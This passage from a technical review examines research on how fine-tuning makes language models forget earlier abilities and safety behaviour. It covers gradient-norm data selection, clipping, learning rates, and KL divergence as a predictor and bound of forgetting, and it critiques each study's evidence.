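|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lowest norms | 8.4% | 50.2 | 60.1 |
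| | Near the median | 10.2% | 42.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Lowest norms | 13.3% | 45.5 | 44.5 |
| | Near the median | 18.3% | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Lowest norms | 3.0% | 48.6 | 56.3 |
| | Near the median | 6.0% | 42.8 | 58.1 |

Fine-tuning on low-norm examples preserved more safety and truthfulness, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points. The researchers recommend examples near the median as a default and low-norm ones where safety matters most. They conclude that damage rises steadily with the gradient norm. Both experiments are consistent with this, but neither compares low, median and high norms together.

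The same runs give much weaker evidence about forgetting in general. On four benchmarks of common sense, science and reading, choosing examples near the median left scores within 1.6 points of those from ordinary fine-tuning. It helped Qwen3-4B retain mathematics. After all four tasks, the model's mathematics score had fallen from 76.6% to 40.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and from 69.9% to 61.8% with the selected examples. In the other two models, the selection reduced the worst drop at any single stage (from 11.8 points to 2.7 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 8.4 to 5.4 in Llama-3.1-8B), but did not reduce forgetting of the earlier tasks by the end of training.

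### Why short answers have high norms

To find out what the high-norm examples were, Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly examples with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Group | Mean gradient norm | Mean loss per token | Mean answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low norm | 1.35 | 1.67 | 202 tokens |
| Near the median | 3.89 | 2.33 | 55 tokens |
| High norm | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 tokens |

Many of the high-norm examples were classification tasks or questions about a given text, where the expected answer is a word or a short phrase. The aligned model would have written a long reply, a difference Bach and colleagues call a format mismatch. It therefore assigns a low probability to the short answer even when the content is unremarkable.

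Short answers can also have high norms without any mismatch, because they have fewer token gradients to cancel in the average. If token gradients were independent and had equal norms, the gradient norm of a 202-token answer would be about a quarter of that of an 11.5-token answer. The two groups' norms differ by a factor of 12, so averaging could explain much of the difference, but not all of it. Because the comparison doesn't hold length fixed, the gradient norm may have partly picked out short answers.

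Filtering by loss may also explain part of the benefit that Bach and colleagues attribute to the gradient norm. In the four-task experiments, their method first discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch's average, then selects by gradient norm from the roughly 68% that remain. In one test on Qwen3-4B, they kept 60% of each batch, so the norm excluded only about one in eight of the examples that had passed the loss filter. The attack success rate was still 6.6%, compared with 11.8% for random selection and 16.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

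However, when a model is trained on another model's answers, its loss on those answers only weakly predicts how much it forgets.

Training on short answers doesn't always do more damage either. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to classify how well a product matches a shopper's search, either with written reasoning before the label or with the label alone. They could raise the learning rate fivefold without much extra loss of general ability only when they trained on the label alone. They attribute this to a label containing far fewer unlikely tokens than a page of reasoning. They measured instruction following, mathematics and programming rather than safety, which may explain why their results differ from those of Bach and colleagues.

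### Closer to the pretrained model, but less safe

Bach and colleagues also measured the KL divergence of the fine-tuned models from two reference models, the original pretrained model and the aligned model at which fine-tuning began:

| Model | Training examples | KL to pretrained | KL to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Highest norms | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 |
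| Llama-3.1-8B | Highest norms | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The models that lost the most safety ended up closest to the pretrained model, so KL to the pretrained model alone would rank the runs in exactly the wrong order. The pretrained model had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so staying close to it does not help preserve refusals. KL to the aligned model gives the right order in both models. To measure the forgetting of an ability with KL, the reference model must have that ability.

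The researchers take the table as evidence for "elasticity", the tendency of fine-tuning to pull an aligned model back toward its pretrained behaviour, and they suggest that high-norm examples do so most strongly. The KL figures fit that idea, but the evidence from gradient directions is harder to accept. The researchers compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights to the pretrained weights. In each chosen part of the network, they used only the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most. In part of the last layer of a Qwen model, the average cosine was 0.119 for high-norm examples and 0.104 for those near the median. But a training step goes against the gradient, so with the vectors as the paper defines them, a positive cosine means that the step moves those weights away from the pretrained model. Either the paper omits a sign change or this result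 counts against its explanation.

A penalty on the KL from the aligned model did little for safety. Over the four tasks, it changed the attack success rate from 36.7% to 33.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 43.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 17.8% in Qwen3-4B. It did help Qwen2.5-7B to keep its mathematics after the medical training, with a score of 70.8% instead of 55.3%, so the penalty had some effect, just not on refusals. (Other studies of KL penalties have had more success.)

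### Clipping the gradient or lowering the learning rate

If large gradients cause forgetting by producing large updates, clipping them should reduce it. Bach and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. Lowering the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced the attack success rate from 36.7% to 31.2%, and lowering it to 0.1 gave 32.4%. Choosing examples with gradient norms near the median gave 10.2%. They conclude that forgetting depends on the choice of examples rather than on gradient size alone.

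The test can't fully support that conclusion because it used the AdamW optimizer, which largely undoes clipping that shortens every gradient by the same factor. Clipping also shortens the average gradient of a whole batch, so even after clipping, an example with a norm of 16.77 has over four times as much influence on that average as one with a norm of 3.89. Removing the higher-norm example would eliminate its influence.

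Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, tested much lower limits, again with AdamW. They taught two models facts about 200 fictional authors and measured the average change on four general benchmarks. Before training, the models answered about 53% of multiple-choice questions about the authors correctly. The last row shows a run with the usual limit of 1 and a lower learning rate:

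| Clipping limit | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: old benchmarks | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: old benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| 0.1 | 82.3% | −8.4 | 83.0% | −10.1 |
| 0.01 | 81.8% | −8.3 | 82.5% | −8.5 |
| 0.001 | 71.8% | −7.1 | 78.0% | −3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 58.5% | −4.6 | 62.8% | −0.4 |
| 1, lower learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |

Cutting the clipping limit from 1 to 0.01 barely changed learning or forgetting in either model. Lowering it further reduced both, probably because of the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator, which is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. When Qwen3-4B's 4 billion derivatives have a combined norm of 0.01, a typical one is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. That is about 16 times the constant, so Adam still cancels most of the clipping. At a limit of 0.0001, a typical derivative is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the constant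 dominates the denominator and shrinks the update to roughly a seventh of its normal size, much as a lower learning rate would.

Directly lowering the learning rate worked better for Qwen than the tightest clipping in both respects. The two methods were closer for Llama, where a clipping limit of 0.001 gave a reasonable compromise. Prashant and colleagues dismiss small clipping limits altogether, which seems too strong for Llama.

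At the lower learning rate, Qwen learned well under half as much as before. Lowering the rate reduced learning far less in Lin and colleagues' experiments, in which three models learned to do medical calculations from patient notes. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the models averaged 55.8% on the medical task and 38.1% on tests of general ability. At 0.000001, they averaged 53.4% and 69.2%. The fivefold cut therefore lowered the medical score by 2.4 points and kept general ability 31 points higher. The studies probably differ because of what the models had to learn. Most tokens in the medical answers were already easy for the models to predict, whereas the names and biographies of made-up authors were new to Qwen.

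Adam can also cause forgetting that barely shows up in the gradient norm. A token that never appears in the fine-tuning data might have a probability of one in a million, and its logit then has an equally tiny gradient, which adds almost nothing to the norm. But that gradient keeps pushing the logit down, and Adam can turn it into nearly full-length steps. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) attributes forgetting after a change of subject matter to this effect in the output embeddings, the vectors used to compute each token's logit. In seven settings, raising Adam's small constant for those vectors alone removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting without reducing what the model learned.

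### Turning the norm into a limit on forgetting

Prashant and colleagues do use the gradient norm in a theorem. They bound the rise in the old task's loss from one SGD step by

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le C_1\,\alpha\,\|g_{\text{new}}\| + C_2\,\alpha^2\,\|g_{\text{new}}\|^2$$

The first term covers the case where the old and new gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and the second covers the worst possible curvature. C₁ and C₂ depend on the model, and the theorem holds only if the model's weights and inputs stay within fixed limits. The paper also shows that the gradient norm is at most a constant times the square root of the fine-tuning loss L, which makes the leading term proportional to α√L.

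This last step can be very loose for text the model finds unlikely. If the correct token has a probability of one in a million, their inequality limits the gradient norm at the logits to 5.3, although the true maximum is 1.41. The bound also ignores direction, so it gives the same limit for an update that improves the old task as for one that damages it.

The bound motivates a method called FINCH, which sets the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the loss. The steps are small while the loss is high, usually early in training, and grow as it falls. On the fictional authors task, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% with an average change of +0.1 on the old benchmarks, and Llama-3-8B reached 84.3% with an average change of −1.2. Summed over two models and three tasks, the average drops totaled 3.9 points, compared with 61.9 for ordinary SFT.

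So a model can learn the new facts with little forgetting if it takes smaller steps at the right time. This is good evidence for the method but not for the theorem behind it, because the theorem covers SGD and the experiments used AdamW.

### From one step to a whole run

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, built a model of what each step does that includes direction, which gradient norms leave out. They found that the model didn't predict forgetting over a full run.

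Su and Zhang trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using LoRA and SGD with clipping. In the main set-up, a model first learned made-up facts, each with one of four possible answers, and then learned a second batch of similar facts. For 64 facts from the first batch, they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. The model has forgotten a fact when the fact's margin falls below zero.

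They picked eight directions in weight space from the gradients of some of the protected facts. They moved the weights slightly along each direction at various points in a run, replayed the same training batches, and recorded how each margin changed. From these measurements they predicted the effect of other small moves. At the lowest learning rate, the predicted and measured changes had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 across six models.

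Su and Zhang then wrote down five predictions about forgetting and later divergence between runs, with criteria for success, and tested them on new data. All five failed. One was that a statistic would rank facts by how badly the model would predict them. Its rank correlation with the actual errors was 0.639 on the original facts and 0.075 on new ones. Another was that changing the direction of added noise would change the forgetting rate by 0.145, but they measured a change of 0.032.

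The main reason is that forgetting a typical fact takes a much larger weight change than Su and Zhang tested. In Qwen3-0.6B, they checked the predictions for weight changes up to 0.080 long, where the relative error was already 37%. The typical margin was 0.71 and fell by about 0.50 per unit of movement, so the weights would have to move about 0.71/0.50, or 1.4, to forget a typical fact. That is 18 times as far as they had checked. Random variation between batches alone moves the weights about 0.77 over a 40-step run, so every run leaves the region in which the predictions are known to work. Su and Zhang also prove that accuracy inside such a region, however high, doesn't determine what happens outside it.

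They could still set a limit on the risk for some facts. Let d be the smallest distance between a fact's margin and a boundary just above zero during one trial run. Let R be the most that the prediction could shift because the margin's sensitivity to the weights changes during the run. If R is smaller than d, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d-R)^2}{2\,(V + c\,(d-R)/3)}\right)$$

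V estimates how much the margin varies because batches are chosen at random, and c is the most that one step can move it. Clipping keeps c finite, so under SGD a limit on the gradient norm does help to limit forgetting. With invented values of d = 0.7, R = 0.1, V = 0.04 and c = 0.05, the formula gives 2.7%. Su and Zhang certify a fact if the result is below 5%, so this fact would pass. If R were 0.3, the result would be 18% and the fact would fail.

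Across 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed, the formula certified 23.8% of the facts that had survived the trial run. The models forgot none of them in 34,256 checks, each of which tested one fact in one new run. A simplified version that sets R to zero certified 81.0% of the facts, but in 14 of the 112 combinations the model forgot at least one of them. In every such case, the forgotten fact's R was at least as large as d. The condition R < d seems to explain most of the formula's reliability, because the models never forgot any fact that met it, certified or not. Most facts that failed the condition also survived, so the full formula is safe but very cautious.

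The mathematical guarantee covers the linear approximation, and the evidence that it holds for the actual models is experimental. For a 40-step run, the measurements take about as much compute as 38 complete runs. Repeating the fine-tuning 59 times without losing a fact would establish the same 5% limit with 95% confidence. For an 80-step run, the measurements take as much compute as 68 runs, which is more than the 59 repetitions would need. With Adam, the effects of the small test moves were no longer proportional to the size of the moves after about ten steps, so Su and Zhang restrict their bounds to SGD.

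## The finding that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor* (September 2025, then at the ICLR 2026 conference), Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts how much a fine-tuned model has forgotten, regardless of the training method. The best predictor they found was the forward KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over the new task's prompts. Computing it requires no data from the old tasks, which is convenient but also makes its success rather surprising.

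### RL against SFT on the same prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues started their language-model experiments from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open chat model. They trained copies of it on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools, using the same prompts for SFT and for RL with GRPO. The RL reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there was no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only solutions that reached the right final answer.

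The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning and forgetting. With RL, the average score on six old benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT, it fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop in the old scores. SFT on chemistry gave much the same trade-off in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. RL also caused less forgetting in a robot-control model, which learned to pick up a can and was then tested on opening and closing drawers.

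In other studies, lower learning rates for RL probably explain much of the gap in weight displacement between SFT and RL. Here the learning rates overlapped (0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL), so they are unlikely to be the main explanation. The source of the SFT answers may matter more. The mathematics answers came from DeepSeek-R1, which writes long chains of reasoning that a small chat model would almost never produce, and this may be why mathematics training did the most damage.

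### A small task for comparing predictors

RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers built a small version with images. They trained a three-layer network on 500 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and 500 pictures of clothing from FashionMNIST. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Because a digit has several correct labels, just as a question can have several correct written answers, two networks with perfect accuracy can have very different output distributions. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and tested it on clothing.

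RL rewarded any label of the right parity, while SFT trained on labels chosen arbitrarily from the correct ones. One version of the SFT data labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Each method produced about 500 networks, counting checkpoints saved partway through training.

When the researchers plotted forgetting against forward KL, the points for RL and both versions of SFT fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96. This high value is partly expected, because KL and forgetting both tend to grow during a run. The agreement between methods is more impressive. The two sets of SFT labels gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but the same forgetting at the same KL.

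In the language models, the R² was 0.71. The researchers attribute the remaining scatter to noise in the KL and accuracy estimates, and note that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of a least-squares fit with a constant term always average zero, so this doesn't show that every task and method follows the same curve. (In a similar comparison from around the same time, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, equivalent to an R² of 0.27.)

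The researchers also tried other predictors on the image task, again with quadratic fits:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

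Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The L1 weight change is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix can stretch an input vector. Activations are the network's internal values for a given input.

Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL, although Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that no other measure came close. Their conclusion is fair for the measures based on weights and activations. Total variation may have done worse because it hardly distinguishes an output that has become rare from one that has almost vanished. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of C in the three-token toy model from 0.1 to 0.0001 and adds the difference to A's, the total variation is 0.0999 and the forward KL is 0.60. Lowering it to 0.00000001 instead raises the total variation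 only to 0.1000, but raises the forward KL to 1.52.

The result for the Fisher-weighted distance is odd. The researchers computed the Fisher matrix on the old task, so half the squared distance should approximate the KL divergence on that task, which ought to predict forgetting well. Perhaps many runs moved the weights too far for this quadratic approximation to hold.

They did not test the gradient norm or the plain L2 weight displacement. In the language-model runs they did vary the gradient-clipping limit, and it had no significant effect, as we would expect with an Adam-type optimizer. The comparison in the table comes entirely from the image task, so for language models, the evidence that KL predicts forgetting better than weight-based measures do is weaker than the evidence that it predicts forgetting at all.

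### Why RL updates can look sparse

Mukherjee and colleagues had argued earlier in 2025 that RL changes only a small part of a model's weights while SFT changes nearly all of them, which could explain why RL forgets less. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the apparent sparsity came from the number format. They had trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. When they repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared. The updates also had full rank under every method, so RL's changes were not limited to a few directions either.

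In bfloat16, an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is usually lost to rounding, as Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a typical RL learning rate of 0.000003, a full Adam step is 26 times smaller than that. In their RL runs, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until the bfloat16 value changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that after an update in one GRPO run, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights were unchanged, compared with more than 99% of the bfloat16 weights.

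*The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that over whole training runs, RL left 36% to 92% of bfloat16 weights unchanged, while SFT typically left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. This difference may largely reflect RL's smaller steps.

### Is KL divergence the cause?

A correlation between KL and forgetting could come from another difference between the methods. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT on the image task with labels chosen to keep KL as small as possible. For each digit, they took the pretrained network's own probabilities, removed the labels of the wrong parity, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and drew the training label from the result. SFT on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than RL. They also used SFT to train a network on labels generated by an RL-trained one. The SFT network matched the RL network's trade-off between learning and forgetting, to within noise.

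The two results show that SFT can cause as little forgetting as RL if it uses the right training labels. They don't completely isolate the effect of KL, because labels close to the network's existing predictions also produce smaller gradients and probably smaller changes in the weights and activations. An experiment that held those changes fixed and varied only the KL would be stronger evidence, but it is hard to see how to run one.

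RL differs from SFT in two respects that could explain its smaller KL. It trains on the model's own answers, and it lowers the probability of bad ones. A paper by Lai and colleagues (2025) had credited the negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two on the chemistry task with four objectives:

| Objective | Whose answers? | Negative examples? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Low |
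| 1–0 REINFORCE | The model's own | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models' | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models' | No | High |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the model and trains only on the correct ones, so it is SFT on fresh, filtered on-policy data. SimPO learns from pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The two on-policy objectives also reached the same chemistry accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence. This is good evidence that on-policy data matters more than negative examples. However, it comes from one task, and the researchers did not test RL on answers from an outdated copy of the model.

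### The theorem behind the name

RL's Razor is the claim that, of all the ways to solve a new task, RL tends to find the one closest in KL to the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards of 0 or 1.

Let p be the model's distribution over answers and p(S) the probability that an answer is correct. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives a distribution p_S. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

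$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\|p_S) - \ln p(S)$$

The last term doesn't depend on q, and KL(q‖p_S) is zero only when q equals p_S. So p_S is the closest always-correct distribution to p in reverse KL. A policy-gradient step, the basic update in RL, moves the model towards p_S, because it raises the probability of correct answers in proportion to how often the model samples them. The theorem treats training as repeated rounds of computing p_S and refitting the model to it, and concludes that the model converges to

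$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

P* is the set of always-correct distributions and Π is the set of distributions that the model can represent.

Suppose B and C are both correct in the toy model, which starts at (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Its success rate is 30%, and the closest always-correct distribution is (0, 0.667, 0.333), with a reverse KL of −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats. SFT on examples that always use C would move the model toward (0, 0, 1), with a reverse KL of 2.30 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that the minimum is always −ln of the original success rate. A model that starts with a success rate of 1% needs at least 4.6 nats to become always correct, so even ideal RL needs a large KL to learn a hard task.

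The proof needs strong assumptions. The number of possible answers must be finite, and the model must belong to an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from a normalising term. Neural networks generally don't belong to one, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers also assume that the model gives every answer some probability and that it can reach perfect accuracy. These assumptions can't both be true if any answer is wrong, so the result makes sense only as a limit. Each round must also refit the model to p_S completely, or with errors whose sum over all rounds is finite.

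Ordinary policy gradient takes a small step instead of refitting the model completely, and this changes the result even in the toy. The gradient of the success rate with respect to each logit is the token's probability times its reward minus the average reward. That is −0.21 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.07 for C. B's logit therefore rises twice as fast as C's, and B pulls ahead. Following the gradient in very small steps until the success rate is 99% gives:

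| Training | Probabilities of A, B, C | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible | (0.01, 0.66, 0.33) | 1.14 | 2.62 |
| Policy gradient | (0.010, 0.925, 0.065) | 1.35 | 2.71 |
| SFT on C alone | (0.0054, 0.0046, 0.99) | 2.23 | 3.93 |

Policy gradient stays much closer to the original model than SFT on C does, but it doesn't find the closest solution. If training continues, the probability of C eventually goes to zero. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves the general pattern for GRPO without a KL penalty, the setting of the language-model experiments in *RL's Razor*. On average, each update increases the ratio of a likelier correct answer's probability to that of a less likely one. The objective doesn't counteract this, because all distributions that give only correct answers earn the same reward.

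The theorem also doesn't cover graded rewards. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the probability of the best answers starts at one in six or higher and falls almost to zero during training, even though the average reward keeps rising. This happens with exact gradients, and a KL penalty doesn't prevent it.

The theorem minimises reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the better predictor of forgetting. This mismatch is a problem, but not a decisive one. The forward KL from the original model to an always-correct model is infinite, because the original model gave wrong answers some probability. But at any fixed success rate below 100%, the same distribution minimises both forward and reverse KL. It keeps the original proportions among the correct answers and among the wrong ones. The two measures can rank other distributions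 differently. In particular, forward KL penalises the loss of a less common correct answer more heavily than reverse KL does, and policy gradient tends to cause this loss.

The weaker claim that on-policy training stays fairly close to the original model is easier to defend, because this training can reinforce only answers that the model samples. In these experiments, GRPO sampled 64 answers to each prompt, so an answer with a probability of 0.0001 would appear in about 0.6% of the groups. If an SFT dataset contains that same answer, training can raise its probability in every pass through the data.

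### Why should the new task say anything about the old ones?

KL on chemistry prompts measures changes in the answers to chemistry questions. A model with separate weights for chemistry could change those answers completely without forgetting anything else. Real models use many of the same weights for different tasks, so some connection between KL on the new task and forgetting is plausible, but shared weights don't explain why forward KL should predict forgetting so well.

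Shenfeld and colleagues also measured the angle between each update on the image task and the gradient of the clothing loss. Updates that produced a larger KL change on the digits pointed more in the direction that raises the clothing loss. The angle doesn't depend on the length of the update, so longer steps alone can't explain this pattern.

The researchers also compared an RL model and an SFT model that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. They checked whether random Wikipedia paragraphs with similar internal vectors in the original model still had similar vectors after fine-tuning. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, where 1 means perfect agreement. SFT had therefore changed how the model represents text unrelated to the task. This suggests interference between tasks, but activation changes predicted forgetting poorly on the image task. The researchers say the mechanism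 is still unknown and mention interference and limited capacity as possibilities.

A direct guarantee against forgetting needs KL on the old task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that

$$\text{change in old-task reward} \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum answer length in tokens, and D_old is the average forward KL per token on old-task prompts, with the old model writing the answers. If B is 1 and H is 200, a D_old of 0.0001 limits the change to 0.1. At 0.01, the limit is 1, which is no limit at all. KL on the new task doesn't appear in the formula, and Luo and colleagues argue that it can stand in for D_old only when the new and old tasks are similar enough. (They also report substantial forgetting under RL.)

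### A model of forgetting with two modes

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse a much simpler setting, taken from *Retaining by Doing*. The model's output distribution has two parts, or modes, one for old behaviour and one for new:

$$q_\beta = \beta\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{new}}$$

The model already represents both modes perfectly, and training only sets β, the share of probability on the old one. SFT on new data minimises KL(p_new‖q_β), which equals −ln(1 − β) if the modes don't overlap. This loss is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0. Any probability on the old mode raises the loss, however good the old behaviour is, so SFT moves all the probability to the new mode.

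The drain slows as it proceeds. If β is the softmax share given by a single logit, gradient descent in very small steps lowers that logit at a rate of β, so β falls at a rate of β²(1 − β). It falls about 14 times more slowly at β = 0.1 than at β = 0.5. The theorem describes where SFT ends up, and a short run may stop well before that.

The paper represents RL by a reverse-KL objective, KL(q_β‖p_α), where the target p_α gives the old mode a share α. The minimum is at β = α, so the old mode survives. Training could still damage it by moving its centre, so Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also calculate the force on that centre when it starts in the right place. For two bell curves of the same shape, the force comes only from outputs of the old mode that look as if they might belong to the new one. Under the target distribution, the average probability of this confusion is at most

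$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;e^{-\delta^2/8}$$

where δ is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. With α = 0.5, the limit is 0.068 at a distance of 4 and 0.00017 at a distance of 8. A similar limit holds for confusion under the model's own distribution. Reverse KL can therefore adjust a distant new mode with almost no effect on the old one.

However, the comparison favours reverse KL because its target, unlike the SFT target, already contains the old mode. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) also points out that the result depends on the targets as well as the objectives. With p_new alone as the target, both directions of KL are smallest at β = 0. If 20% of the SFT data comes from the old mode, SFT keeps the old mode at 20%. In the language-model experiments of RL's Razor, RL used no KL penalty and a reward for the new task only, so it had no target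 that explicitly included old behaviour.

The two-mode model also has no prompts. The probabilities of old and new behaviour sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other, as might happen if a model had two ways to answer one question. But a language model has a separate distribution over answers for each question, so making a chemistry answer more likely doesn't directly make the answers to a trivia question less likely. The analysis may therefore explain how a model loses its old ways of answering the prompts it trains on, but it doesn't explain why its answers to other prompts get worse.

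## Later tests of KL divergence, as a predictor and as a penalty

Since Shenfeld and colleagues reported that forward KL on the new task predicts forgetting, other researchers have compared KL with forgetting in more models and on more tasks. Some have also limited KL during training to see whether the model forgets less, which is a better test of whether KL causes forgetting.

### KL and forgetting in other models

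*Retaining by Doing* compared three ways of training small chat models on instruction following, on MMLU questions or on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Self-SFT used the starting model's own correct answers, ordinary SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-weight Llama model, and RL used GRPO. The researchers estimated forward KL from 100 evaluation examples of the new task and measured the average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests. Each cell below gives the KL and then the drop in percentage points:

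| Model | New task | Self-SFT | Ordinary SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Instruction following | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| | MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| | Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instruction following | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| | MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| | Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

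The modest correlation of 0.52 comes from pooling all 18 pairs. The KL values are presumably totals over whole answers, given their size, and they are far larger on Countdown than on the other tasks. Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and forgot nothing, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 after self-SFT on MMLU and lost 14 points. Within each new task, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These figures are rough because each uses only six pairs, but they suggest that KL and forgetting are much more closely related within a task than the pooled correlation indicates.

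Most of that strength comes from the gap between RL and SFT. In every row, GRPO, the RL method, had the lowest KL and the least forgetting. Between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six rows, so KL was no help here in choosing between SFT datasets. KL was estimated from only 100 examples, which adds noise that matters most when two runs have similar KL.

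A less favourable result comes from Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained chat models on raw documents, either 5,000 invented news articles about changes in the world or 3,226 biomedical texts. For two of the models, they correlated the KL per token on the training documents with the drop in instruction following and in mathematics:

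| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the biomedical texts, a higher KL usually went with less forgetting. But each correlation rests on only six data points, as the researchers acknowledge. With six points, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the +0.50 correlation runs from about −0.52 to +0.93. The table is therefore compatible with a strong link, no link, or a link on only one kind of document.

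Fine-tuning on the biomedical texts also caused less forgetting, so there was less to predict. Ordinary fine-tuning on the news articles lowered Llama's instruction-following score by 17 points, while on the biomedical texts it didn't lower the score at all. When forgetting is about equally small in all the runs, their ranking is due to chance. The same problem would arise in a comparison of RL runs alone. In *CFA* (2026), for instance, RL changed the average scores of four text-only models on other benchmarks by less than a point.

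The text used to measure KL may also matter. Padmanabhan and colleagues measured KL on documents but tested the models on chat prompts. A model's continuations of a biomedical abstract can change a lot while its replies to users stay the same. In their language-model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on prompts from a question-answering or tool-use task, which are closer in form to the tests of forgetting.

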